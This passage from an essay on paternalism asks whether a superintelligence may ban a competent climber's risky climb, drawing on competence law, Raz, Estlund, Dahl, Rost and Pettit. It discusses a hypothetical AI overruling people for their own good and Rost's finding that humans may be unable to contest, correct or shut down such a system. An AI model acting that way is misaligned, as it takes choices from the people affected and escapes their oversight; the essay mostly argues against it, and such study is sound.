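On the threshold model, the woman has twice what she needs, and the newcomer's extra 9,900 points are irrelevant. This explains how average people could sometimes be justified in restricting someone with 30 points, while gifted people are not justified in restricting average people. But the model depends on a fair description of the task. If the task is to decide sensibly whether to go up a mountain, 50 points may be plenty. If it is to decide as well as any mind could, only the most able mind passes, and the threshold model becomes the relative model in practice.

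Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, points out that how much ability a person has is a matter of fact, but whether it is enough to let her decision stand, right or wrong, is a moral judgement. So the superintelligence could measure the climber's understanding precisely and still not have shown that she has too little to decide for herself.

### Raising the bar

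Wikler returned to the problem in a 2009 chapter, "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement", where he asks what would happen if some people became far more intelligent and the rest did not. The economist Robin Hanson quotes it at length in *Future Incompetence*. Wikler observes that people with mild or even moderate intellectual disabilities often do not seem slow to themselves while living on certain farms, but do as soon as they move to the city. The majority has arranged the city to suit itself, which makes these people incompetent there, and humane governments then take away some of their rights to protect them from its dangers.

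Suppose the mind with 10,000 points redesigns the world so that the woman's task requires 500. The task might be borrowing money for a house, with a new kind of mortgage whose terms change every minute in response to thousands of conditions. Because she still has only 100 points, the threshold model now classes her as incompetent, with some reason, since she would probably lose the house. A mind that can make tasks harder can therefore get the relative model's result while claiming to use the threshold model.

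Wikler asks whether cognitively enhanced people would be within their rights to take away everyone else's, presumably for humane reasons, and answers, "In a word: yes." His answer is tentative and holds only in certain circumstances, but it is consistent, because he won't exempt the majority from a rule that it applies to other people. He wonders whether average people should distrust self-appointed guardians, or whether they would object only because the rule now applied to them. Consistency could also support the opposite conclusion. If average people would resent losing their rights because others had made the world more complicated, perhaps they should restore some of the rights they have taken from people already in that position.

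Gentzel (2023), in *Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, replies to Wikler on behalf of classical liberalism, which puts individual liberty first and distrusts government interference. According to Gentzel, classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict incompetent people for their own good, but does not allow enhanced people to restrict people of normal ability. This correctly bases paternalism on incompetence rather than mere inferiority, and it seems to meet the challenge as long as the bar stays at 50.

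But Wikler could accept the principle and say that normal people would have *become* incompetent once everyday tasks took 500 points. Blocking this answer requires a standard of competence that does not rise with the difficulty of the surrounding world. Under such a standard, normal people would keep the right to sign mortgages they could not understand, and many would suffer for it. Some people whom present laws restrict would also gain freedom, since they would have managed well on the farm. Gentzel might welcome that, having suggested that classical liberalism could protect disenfranchised groups. It is less clear that classical liberalism could stop the redesign itself, because it is better at forbidding interference than at obliging anyone to keep the world simple.

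It seems to matter who made the decision harder. If a bank writes a mortgage its customers cannot understand, it should not use their confusion as a reason to run their finances. It should first offer them one they can understand. This won't always be possible, and if the complex mortgages made houses much cheaper, a customer might prefer to have one and let an adviser handle it. But she would then be delegating a task, and she could dismiss the adviser. Even if the complexity did justify some supervision without her consent, the supervision would cover only mortgages.

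The mind might instead offer to raise her 100 points to 500. Bognar's *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement* (2025) imagines a liberal state that offers everyone safe genetic enhancements. Many people irrationally refuse them out of distrust, and their descendants fall behind. Bognar argues that the state may not treat the refusal as a sign of incompetence, because people's choices can still be their own even when they have brought a kind of irrationality on themselves. He would keep everyone's political and legal rights equal as long as people can take part in social and political life. That condition is reasonable now, but a thorough enough redesign could leave unenhanced people unable to meet it.

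None of this does much to justify a ban on the climb. The mountain, the climber's nerves and the difficulty of deciding whether to climb are the same as before the superintelligence existed. Unless the superintelligence changes one of these, it can claim that the decision now takes 500 points only by demanding a better decision than people needed to make before.

### Inside the circle

John Rawls gives the best-known account of why differences above a minimum need not affect people's standing. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he bases equality on what he calls a range property. Being inside a circle is one example, because every point inside is equally inside, wherever it lies. For Rawls, the relevant property is moral personality, the capacity to have a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice. People have this capacity in different degrees, but everyone who has at least the minimum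 is fully entitled to equal justice. The woman with 100 points and the mind with 10,000 could both meet that minimum, in which case they would have equal standing.

Equal standing is different from competence at a particular task. The woman who cannot follow the new mortgage has the same standing as before, so she can demand a justification for the redesign and a say in how complicated ordinary life should become, claims she would not have under the threshold model alone.

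Critics, including Richard Arneson, ask why it should matter so much whether people have the minimum capacity to think about their own good, and not at all how far they exceed it. If this capacity earns people respect, a greater capacity might seem to earn them more. Ian Carter replies that respecting people involves declining to look past the minimum and grade them. Polling station staff do roughly this when they check that voters are on the register without asking how closely they have followed the news. A mind that perceived people's inner lives directly could hardly avoid seeing how their abilities differ, but it could still refuse to rank them on that basis.

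The edge of the circle is also hard to locate. Rawls counts infants because they will normally develop the capacity, but this reason does not cover people with cognitive disabilities so severe that they never will. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan examines whether common beliefs about the status of such people are consistent with common beliefs about animals of similar ability, and he thinks the prospect of enhancement makes some of these problems worse.

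If a boundary separates persons from animals, another might separate superior beings from ordinary persons. Having more of the abilities humans already have would not obviously create a new boundary, so the superintelligence would need to name an ability that humans lack altogether. Direct perception of other people's pain is a natural candidate, but the climber can run her own life without it, as everyone always has. Even if this ability did give the superintelligence a higher status, that might strengthen its claims on its own behalf without giving it any claim to manage her welfare.

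### A threshold test in use

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, applies a threshold test to real decisions. It presumes that adults can make their own decisions. A person is unable to make a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this a "functional" test because it concerns how the person decides. An unwise decision alone does not show that she lacks capacity.

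The test does not measure a person against how well anyone else would decide. Officials also may not fail a person because they themselves explained things badly. Under *Persons who lack capacity*, the first part of the Act, she counts as understanding the information if she can follow an explanation suited to her circumstances, for instance in simple language or with pictures. The law requires the people explaining to lower the bar for understanding as far as they can, whereas the mind in the example raised it from 50 to 500.

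Nobody tests climbers for capacity before they set off, but on the ordinary facts the climber would pass easily. She knows the odds, can remember them, has compared the risk with what the summit means to her and can say what she has decided. The Act also requires that any inability result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, and she has neither. The ordinary human mind is impaired only by comparison with a superintelligence, so a superintelligence that called it impaired would be relying on the relative model again.

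### Does she have to know what it will feel like?

Under the Act, relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision, but the Act does not specify whether this covers what those consequences feel like. In *Transformative Choice and Decision-Making Capacity*, Black, Forsberg and Skelton looked for an answer in medical treatment cases and found that the courts seem to require more of adolescents than of adults.

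In one case from the 1990s, a Jehovah's Witness under sixteen refused a blood transfusion. The judge found him intelligent and calm, and accepted that he knew he might die, but held that he could not decide because he did not fully grasp the pain and fear ahead of him, or the distress of watching his family suffer. The doctor expected him to fight for breath but had chosen not to explain how frightening this would be, and the judge had thought it wrong to ask whether he knew. Several legal scholars quoted by Black and colleagues note that most adults would fail such a test, since few know what dying is like.

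The leading adult cases go the other way. In 2002 a patient known as Ms B asked doctors to switch off her ventilator. One of her consultants argued that she could not give informed consent until she had experienced a spinal rehabilitation unit. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, rejected this, saying, "It is not possible to experience before choosing in many medical situations." The consultant's view would have required Ms B to go to the unit before she could decide whether to go. In a later case about contraception, a local authority argued that a woman had to be able to envisage what caring for a child would involve before she could be judged able to decide. The judge refused to require this, partly because such a demanding test would blur the line between whether a person can decide and what would be best for her.

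To declare the climber incompetent, the superintelligence has to hold her to the standard that the court applied to the boy. There is a serious argument for that standard. Black and colleagues think the Act tests whether people can choose sensibly given their own values, and that is hard to do without some idea of how the outcomes will feel. L. A. Paul thinks people need to know this first-hand. Paul's critics think an estimate based on similar experiences, statistics and what others tell them is enough.

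If first-hand knowledge were necessary, the climber would fail the test, along with almost everyone who has never had severe nerve pain. Black and colleagues point out that most of these people would keep their legal capacity, because their ignorance does not come from an impairment. If an estimate is enough, the climber should pass, since she can base one on her own past pains and what patients tell her. Black and colleagues conclude that there are good reasons in principle for the test for adults to include understanding what outcomes feel like, but that the value of letting adults make their own important choices may justify leaving it out.

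The superintelligence might say that the courts merely chose the convenient answer. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon lend this some support in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (2023), where they argue that informed consent works poorly for transformative experiences. But if they are right, the problem affects every patient who faces something new. That would be a reason to give patients better accounts of what others have gone through, but hardly to declare them all incompetent.

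The climber may be more likely to fail the requirement to weigh information than the requirement to understand it. She might understand the risk and still give it too little weight, as people who had never felt the water may have done in Read and Loewenstein's ice-water experiment. But under the Act she must be *able* to weigh information, and she doesn't have to weigh it correctly. If she hears about the experiment, revises her estimate of the pain and thinks again, she is weighing the information, even if she then chooses badly.

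### Should the bar rise with the stakes?

Many doctors and philosophers would require a patient to understand more when she is risking her life than when she is risking a rash. The superintelligence could use this idea to require a high level of understanding from the climber, since years of nerve pain would be a terrible outcome.

Den Hartogh agrees that the stakes matter but thinks that people who raise the bar in this way are really weighing four things at once: the harm a decision may do, its importance by the person's own values, how far overruling her would infringe her autonomy, and her ability to decide. He would weigh them openly and give up both the threshold and the sharp line between soft and hard paternalism. This makes the climber's liberty less secure, because her competence alone would no longer settle the matter. Her case for climbing is still fairly strong. The possible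 harm is severe but has a 1 in 200 chance of happening, she has wanted the climb for twenty years, a ban would be a major intrusion, and nothing is wrong with her ability to decide.

Den Hartogh's list does not include the other party's intelligence. Intelligence could matter indirectly, by making the estimate of harm more accurate, but the climber already accepts the superintelligence's odds. A mixed model gives superior ability a more direct role. According to *Epistocratic Paternalism*, taking over is plausibly justified when one person's competence is low enough and the other would do sufficiently better. A vast gap in ability satisfies only the second condition. The superintelligence would still have to show that the climber's own competence is low, unless a large enough improvement could make up for almost any level of competence. The model would then be relative, and the woman with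 100 points would lose her right to decide as soon as the mind with 10,000 could improve her life enough.

A finding of incompetence would also apply to more choices than the ban does. Den Hartogh accepts the philosopher Mark Wicclair's point that a person who is not competent to accept an option is not competent to refuse it either, because she lacks the authority to make that choice. If the climber is not competent to decide to climb, she cannot validly decide to stay at home. Some operations carry a risk of lasting nerve pain. If an adult who has never had such pain is not competent to accept a 1 in 200 chance of it, she can neither consent to such an operation nor refuse it, and somebody else must decide whether it goes ahead.

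## Does knowing better give a right to decide?

According to the authority premise, if the climber is unfit to decide about the climb, the superintelligence may decide for her because it understands suffering. Even if it does understand suffering and knows what would be best for her overall, it would still need a right to be obeyed. Philosophers have disagreed about whether wisdom gives someone that right since Plato proposed that philosophers should be kings.

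### Obeying for one's own reasons

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is the best support for the authority premise. On this account, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people follow the reasons that already apply to them better than judging for themselves would. A novice sailor in a storm, for example, is more likely to get home alive if she obeys the skipper.

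Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions in Raz's account:

1. Normal justification: the person would do better by her own reasons if she let the authority's commands guide her.
2. Independence: in this matter, doing what reason requires is more important than deciding for oneself.
3. Dependence: the authority bases its commands on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to her.

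A command that meets these conditions replaces the person's own judgment about what to do, because the authority has already weighed the reasons for her. If the sailor obeyed only when she agreed, she would gain little from having a skipper.

The climber's reasons include her dread of nerve pain, her wish to reach the summit and whatever she owes her family. On the earlier figures, each climb brings her about nine days of nerve pain on average. If she would still think the summit worth more than that once she fully understood the pain, her reasons favour going, and obeying a ban would make her follow them less well. If she would think it worth less, obeying would help her follow them better. So the normal justification condition supports a superintelligence that tells some climbers to go and others to stay. A superintelligence that forbade all such climbs because pain is terrible would fail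 the condition, however well it understood pain.

Raz also thinks that what reasons people have is a matter of fact, and that they can be wrong about it. The superintelligence could therefore tell the climber, perhaps correctly, that the summit is worth less than she believes. This makes its case much stronger, because it would no longer have to show that she is mistaken about pain.

The independence condition protects her from being overruled on such grounds. In Raz's view, autonomous people are "part creators of their own moral world", because their projects and commitments partly settle what is valuable for them. The summit matters so much to the climber partly because she has wanted it for twenty years. Someone else might pick a better ambition for her, but it would not be hers in the same way. But nobody needs to decide for herself whether a snow bridge will hold. The superintelligence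 could therefore have the authority to tell the climber to change ropes or turn back before noon, without having any authority over whether she goes.

The condition requires weighing the harm avoided against the importance of making one's own decision, so it cannot protect every choice. If the risk of nerve pain were 1 in 2, avoiding it might well matter more than letting her make up her own mind. At 1 in 200, it is much more plausible that she should decide.

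### Does she have to know that it qualifies?

Kirby asks whether Raz also requires people to reliably believe that the authority meets the other three conditions. In 2006 Raz wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable". He reasoned that people can reliably benefit from authority only if they can tell who has it, since otherwise they obey the right party only by luck. On Kirby's reading, the person must actually believe the authority qualifies, and a reasonable inquiry would have to support that belief. Raz also says that people who obey a legitimate authority keep their "ultimate self-reliance", because they obey on their own judgement.

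This reading makes the ban harder to justify, because the superintelligence has no authority over the climber unless she believes that it qualifies. She would need good grounds for that belief, but according to the ignorance premise she cannot understand the subject on which its judgement is supposed to be better. She might still rely on its record, as patients do with surgeons, provided that she or someone she trusts could check it.

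But Raz also defends governments that promote what is truly good, and Kirby argues that the service conception supports this only if subjects need not believe that the government qualifies as an authority. Raz would therefore have to give up either this defence or the belief condition. Without the belief condition, a superintelligence could have authority over people who did not know it. But it could no longer claim that people who obeyed it were still following their own judgement, and that claim is what makes Raz's account attractive to people who care about freedom.

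Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz gives reasons of the wrong kind for authority, and this objection applies even if every subject knows that obeying would help. Suppose a woman would save more money if she always obeyed her thrifty neighbour. She has a good reason to consult him before buying anything, but he has no right to her obedience. If she buys a coat against his instructions, she may have been foolish, but she has not wronged him. The climber who ignores good advice seems to be in the same position.

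### "What makes you boss?"

The political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He is arguing against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. According to the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he thinks the usual case for epistocracy rests on three claims: some political questions have correct answers, some people know those answers better than others, and their better knowledge justifies giving them authority. Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third, which is close to the authority premise.

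A doctor usually knows far more than her patient about what should be done. But Estlund says in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) that the doctor's right to treat the patient comes mainly from the patient's consent.

Estlund rejects the principle that whoever knows best may rule. He replies that if Catholicism were true, this principle would give Catholics a right to rule everyone else, and if they were powerful enough, they would not have to convince anyone else of it. He thinks a claim to expertise can justify authority only if it is acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Crazy and vicious views do not qualify, so a racist's objection to equality carries no weight. But a mistaken view can still qualify. For example, an atheist may reasonably doubt that the pope knows God's will, even if he does know it.

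The climber might say that a mind without a body cannot know what climbing is worth to her. She could be wrong, but she would not be crazy or vicious, so on Estlund's account her objection is enough to defeat the superintelligence's claim. A perfect record of predicting pain would not be enough to disqualify her objection. After a century of such predictions, it might be unreasonable to doubt the next one, but people could accept them all and still reasonably reject the superintelligence's view of how much pain a summit is worth.

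Estlund makes a similar argument about voting in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003). John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated citizens more votes than others. Estlund grants that a well-educated population tends to rule itself more wisely, but says that people may reasonably deny that the educated part of a population should therefore have more power. Educated people might also be more racist than average, for instance, which could cancel out the benefit. He adds in the 2006 piece that there may be damaging traits nobody has yet thought to check for. Similarly, whatever allows a mind to perceive so much suffering might also distort its judgement.

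Aristotle comes closer than any of them to imagining a superintelligence. He argued that a few wise rulers will usually do worse than a larger group that includes them, but he made an exception for a person so much wiser than everyone else that consulting others would gain nothing. He thought such a person ought to rule, and that it would be ridiculous for others to claim authority over him. Estlund concedes that the benefit of consulting more people cannot rule this case out. His own objection still applies, because it does not depend on how much wiser the ruler is.

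Mulligan argues that Estlund's test would rule out democracy along with every other plausible political arrangement. If so, nobody can use the test to choose a government. The climber's case is easier, because some government has to make the laws, but nobody except the climber has to decide about her climb. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that the test does not block every form of epistocracy, and offers another reason why expertise need not bring authority. The available options may depend on who decides, so someone who chooses poorly from a good set can get a better result than an expert who chooses the best option from a bad set. For example, the climber can reach a summit that she chose to risk only if she makes the decision herself, since the closest option the superintelligence has is to let her reach it.

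Estlund's own theory might support the ban in another way. He thinks that even a mistaken law can bind people if it comes from a democratic procedure that does better than chance and is acceptable to all qualified points of view. A legislature that banned the climb on the superintelligence's advice might therefore have authority that the superintelligence lacked. Such a law could still be objectionable paternalism, but the climber would at least have had a vote in the process that produced it.

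### If the guardian really is wise

The political scientist Robert Dahl made the best-known modern case against guardianship, the rule of people with superior knowledge and virtue. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture he gave in Chile, he tests the idea on nuclear weapons, where the case for leaving decisions to experts looks strongest. He argues that decisions about these weapons are partly moral and that experts have no special moral ability. They also specialise narrowly and overlook simple things. For example, as late as 1982, the American centre that was supposed to warn of a missile attack had no reliable emergency power supply.

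A superintelligence that really knew better would escape these objections. It might also escape Dahl's worries about power, at least if its goodwill were guaranteed. Dahl cites Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt, and observes that people distort what they report to powerful rulers. A superintelligence that read people's brains would not depend on their honesty. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects Dahl's arguments even for human rulers, on the grounds that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others.

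Dahl's point about risk is harder to answer. In an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, an epidemic will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 people. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Each saves 200 people on average, and Dahl says there is no single correct choice between them. People often switch programmes when the same options are worded differently, and experts do so about as often as others. The wording would presumably not change a superintelligence's choice, but consistency alone would not determine which programme it should prefer.

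The climber faces such a choice. Even if she and the superintelligence agree about the odds and how bad the pain would be, one may care more about avoiding the worst outcome and the other about having a chance at the best. On the view that a rational person always chooses the option with the best average outcome, one of them must be making a mistake. But if more than one attitude to risk can be rational, the superintelligence's superior knowledge gives it no ground for imposing its own.

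Dahl also objects that people under guardianship give up their authority permanently rather than delegating it, and can get it back only by revolution. He adds that nobody has found a satisfactory way to choose guardians or to remove those who turn out badly. These objections also apply to a wise ruler, because it may not remain wise, and somebody must first recognise its wisdom.

At the end of the lecture, Dahl argues that even ideal guardians, unlike a democracy, would deny everyone else the freedom to share in making the laws they live under. People would also lose the chance to develop morally by making decisions and learning from their mistakes, which Dahl says is why people reject paternalism in private life. This second argument is weaker for the climber than for a voter, because five years of nerve pain is too much to suffer for a lesson. But people could learn with much less suffering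 from most of the other choices that a superintelligence might take over.

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the well-informed, but his view supports rule by a superintelligence less than it might seem to. According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he argues that uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote, and that epistocracy would at least be less unjust than letting everyone vote. But he does not think that expertise is enough to entitle anyone to power. His "anti-authority tenet" is that incompetence is a reason to deny people power over others. He thinks citizens may object to ignorant voters in much the same way that a defendant may object to a jury that slept through the trial.

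Brennan's principle does very little to justify the superintelligence in stopping the climber. An ignorant voter helps choose a government for millions of people, whereas the climber is choosing for herself. Even if she were incompetent, taking away her power over others would leave her free to climb. The principle might still justify limits on decisions that expose other people to suffering.

### Governing people who cannot follow the reasons

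Estlund and Dahl were thinking of human rulers. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Tony Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens are assumed to be able to follow the reasons for a decision, judge how well it worked and challenge it if it was wrong. It is doubtful that they could do any of this if the ruler thinks in ways that no human can.

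Rost considers a fairly modest arrangement in which a superintelligence sincerely tries to do its job and has authority only over a defined area, such as checking whether countries keep to their treaties. Human institutions control everything else, can override or dissolve its role, and must renew its mandate at intervals. Rost finds that even this arrangement fails four of six tests.

| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
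|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess and accept the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest and control what it does? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels cannot handle? | Fails, but better design may help |
| Resilience | Can the wider system cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design may help |
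| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

The legitimacy failure depends on a distinction between reasoning that people cannot see and reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools could fix the first problem but not the second. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a program that scored offenders' risk of reoffending, although its maker kept its workings secret. Judges had to receive warnings about the program, and its scores could inform their sentences but not determine them. The maker could in principle reveal how the program worked, whereas a superintelligence might be unable to explain its reasoning in a way that a human could follow.

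Non-domination fails because of the gap in ability itself. If people cannot in practice overrule the superintelligence, a written right to do so does not make them free in Rost's sense, even if the superintelligence never abuses its power. Rost thinks existing theory has no answer on either point because nobody has needed one before.

Rost also argues that each safeguard on a superintelligence would depend on the same human ability to judge its work, so if people lacked that ability, several safeguards would fail together. When a central bank explains itself badly, by contrast, legislators can still question its leaders and eventually replace them. Even Raz's modest requirement would be hard to meet, because the superintelligence could influence the measures people used to assess its record.

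Some of this follows from how Rost sets up the problem. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the ruler well enough for the usual safeguards to work, so it is not surprising that the safeguards fail when the gap is radical. It remains uncertain whether a real superintelligence would have to be that far beyond human judgement. To the objection that tests drawn from democratic theory were bound to produce a negative verdict, Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests do not condemn everything, but they may still be unfair to a ruler unlike any the theorists had in mind. Rost also treats failing any one test as enough to reject a proposal, while admitting that no existing institution passes all six perfectly.

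The climber may easily understand the reason for banning the climb, "The pain is three times as bad as you imagine," but not how the superintelligence worked it out. Jurors rely on DNA evidence in much the same way, but they can hear from other experts who understand the method. If no human could understand the superintelligence's method, people would have to judge it by its results.

The ban on climbing fits the principle of subsidiarity less well than the arrangement Rost describes. Under that principle, decisions belong at the lowest level that can make them effectively, and for a choice about one person's body that level is presumably the person. Rost worries that a capable ruler would gradually acquire power by showing that it did each new task better, and a superintelligence allowed to stop a competent adult from climbing would already have a great deal of power.

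### Believing it without obeying it

Raz writes about practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, as distinct from theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe something. A weather forecaster has theoretical authority about tomorrow's rain, but she cannot order anyone to carry an umbrella.

Either kind can exist without the other. In Estlund's example of a fair jury trial, a neighbour who is sure that an acquitted man is guilty must still not punish him, even if the neighbour is right. The verdict limits what the neighbour may do, though it need not change what he believes. By contrast, if the superintelligence's past estimates of nerve pain have been very good, the climber has a strong reason to believe its current estimate over her own guess, but that does not give her a duty to obey the superintelligence.

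Believing the estimate may still change what she ought to do. If she learns that the pain would be so bad that the summit isn't worth the risk, she has good reason to stay at home. But her reason is the pain, so she would have the same reason if a former patient had told her about it, and she would not be obeying anyone in either case.

The superintelligence might ask why the climber trusts it about the pain but not about the whole decision. If it is never wrong about what she should do, all things considered, and it tells her not to go, she has reason to believe it. If she believed it and went anyway, she would be acting irrationally. But people often act against advice they believe, such as a dentist's advice to floss, and this does not give the adviser a right to supervise them. Also, if Raz is correct that people partly settle what is valuable for them by choosing it, the summit's value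 to the climber may depend in part on her decision, so there may not yet be a fact for the superintelligence to know.

Even if the climber had a duty to obey the superintelligence, it would need a separate justification for closing the route. A woman who promises a friend that she will not climb should keep her promise, but the friend may not lock her in the house to make her keep it. Estlund holds that a government can have authority over people who never consented to it, if it would have been wrong of them to refuse consent, but he does not extend this claim to every kind of coercion. It is also hard to see why the climber would be wrong to refuse consent, since the main person she puts at risk is herself.

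## Would kind and accurate control still wrong people?

On the earlier figures, a climber who thinks the summit is worth ten days of nerve pain might think it worth only four if she knew what the pain was like. Each climb causes her about nine days of it, so by her own standards she would be better off staying at home. The superintelligence knows this, wants only her good, and closes the route. Her life goes better by the equivalent of about five days of nerve pain. Leaving aside whether it had any right to rule her, does she have anything to complain about?

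### Living by permission

The republican tradition in political philosophy goes back to a Roman worry about depending on another person's will. Its best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit. On his account, the climber would have a complaint even if the superintelligence had let her go.

Pettit calls the problem domination. In his definition, which Sparrow (2023) quotes in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, one party dominates another if it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary in this sense if the people under it cannot control its use, even if it is used carefully. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. Pettit concludes that the slave is not free, because he acts only with his master's permission.

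Some interference involves no domination. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) takes an example from Pettit. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she restricts him on his own terms. If she kept the key for her own reasons, even out of goodwill, she would be dominating him. Similarly, the climber could ask the superintelligence in January to stop her in June, and it could then stop her without dominating her.

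Sparrow applies Pettit's account to a friendly superintelligence. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Citizens can be free under a government because they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it, but they could not overthrow a superintelligence. Even if it consulted everyone and carried out their wishes, it would do so only as long as it chose.

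Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which is whether people can look each other in the eye without grovelling. He expects that people would pander to a superintelligence, much as dogs and cats work to please their owners. This seems less likely if the superintelligence is as accurate as the argument assumes, because flattery would not fool it. But even then, a climber would know that she needs its permission to climb.

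### A machine that never wants to

Sparrow argues that people would be unfree even under a superintelligence built never to want to harm anyone, though he admits that this case pushes republican intuitions about freedom to their limits. If the machine did want to harm people, it could, so they would still depend on its will. To leave them free, it would have to be *unable* to act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something so limited would really be an agent. The limit would also be dangerous, because the machine's fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

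Pettit makes a similar distinction. According to Simpson, he accepts that a check inside someone's own mind can prevent domination, but only if it disables the person, as a phobia does. A man with a phobia of spiders can't pick one up, whereas a man who disapproves of handling them may change his mind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, eases one of Sparrow's doubts by pointing out that most people are still agents even though they are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun.

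Even so, a built-in limit of this kind would not excuse a superintelligence that bans the climb. A machine that could never act against the climber's interests could still ban it if it judged that the ban served them. Pettit says power must answer to people's interests as *they* judge them. In a passage that Luck quotes, he calls imposing one's own reading of someone's interests on them "an exemplar of domination". To meet his standard, the machine would have to be unable to overrule the climber about her own life, so it could not ban the climb at all.

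### Parents and neighbours

If domination were always wrong, ordinary parental power would be wrong too, because parents can overrule a small child at will, mostly with impunity. Luck quotes the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who accepts that this is domination but argues that parents should have the power anyway, because removing it would deprive children of things that matter more, including adequate care and intimacy. On this view, parents should still choose the least dominating way they can to bring up children.

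Domination can therefore be worth accepting. But small children cannot get the care they need without it, whereas the climber could get most of the benefit of the superintelligence's knowledge by taking its advice.

Luck uses the example of parents in a reply to Sparrow. Luck also argues that if Sparrow is right, people should hope that God does not exist, since even a perfectly good God could interfere with them at will and they could never overthrow him. Luck suggests instead that people should want as much freedom as they can have while something wiser can still overrule them for the right reasons. In one of Luck's imagined futures, a humanity corrupted by luxury sets out to attack alien civilisations, and its superintelligence stops it. That future does seem better than one in which the machine could do nothing. But the superintelligence steps in there to protect the aliens, so the case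 differs from that of the climber, who is no danger to others.

A harder case for Pettit is a superintelligence that could close any route but reliably never does. On his account, it dominates every climber. Simpson argues that the same reasoning would make everyone unfree. He describes a Dalit man, from a caste once called untouchable, who draws water from a village well in India that upper castes also use. Within living memory, people lynched Dalits for this. Suppose every villager now rejects caste, and the man draws his water without thinking of danger. The villagers could still attack him together, and only their convictions prevent it. If other people's convictions cannot make him free, then nobody who lives among people who could gang up on them is free. Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue.

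If the villagers' virtue is enough, perhaps a superintelligence's is too. However, a villager who turned against the man would need others to join him, while a superintelligence could act alone. Simpson considers a similar reply on Pettit's behalf, that only someone who can interfere without help dominates, but rejects it. The difference still seems important, because nobody could restrain a superintelligence the way villagers can restrain one another.

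Others doubt that an unused power takes away any freedom. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues that Pettit's "capacity to interfere" either covers far too much or is just another way of talking about interference. *Freedom and Actual Interference* defends the view that freedom is the absence of interference. On that view, a superintelligence that never closed a route would take away no one's freedom. But the superintelligence did close the climber's route, so she has lost some freedom on either view. The article adds that a law can interfere with people and still leave them freer overall, by protecting them against greater interference. That would not justify the ban, because it protects her from nerve pain, which is not interference by anyone, however much it would limit her life.

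Domination counts seriously against restriction but does not rule it out altogether. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets. He also objects mainly to the power itself. If a superintelligence can close any route it likes, the climber is not free even when it leaves her route open, because she still depends on its permission. To make her free, it would have to give up that power or put it under human control. The objection is therefore strongest before anyone builds such a machine, and Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider researching AI at all.

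### The insult

The climber may simply feel insulted, without thinking about power. In *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, Fox (2019) discusses two influential accounts of this insult. Seana Shiffrin holds that paternalism conveys "a special, generally impermissible, insult to autonomous agents". On her account, paternalists substitute their own judgement or action for another person's because they think theirs is better, in a matter that is properly that person's to control. Jonathan Quong adds that the paternalist must be trying to improve the other person's life. He thinks the judgement behind the attempt, that the person can't manage her own affairs, lowers her moral status.

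A paternalist can insult someone without restricting them. In Fox's example, Angus is trying to give up smoking, and every morning his brother Malcolm gets to the local shops first and buys all of Angus's favourite brand. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights and helps him quit, as Angus wants, but he bypasses Angus instead of talking to him.

Fox doubts that this insult is special, since a burglar also treats his victim as someone whose standing doesn't matter. In Fox's view, paternalism is distinctive because the paternalist cares about the person, and this softens the insult by recognising that she matters for her own sake. On this view, a superintelligence that cared about the climber would insult her less than one that was indifferent to her and wanted only to raise total happiness. If it acted partly to spare itself her pain, as Yudkowsky's aliens might, that part of its motive would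 not soften the insult.

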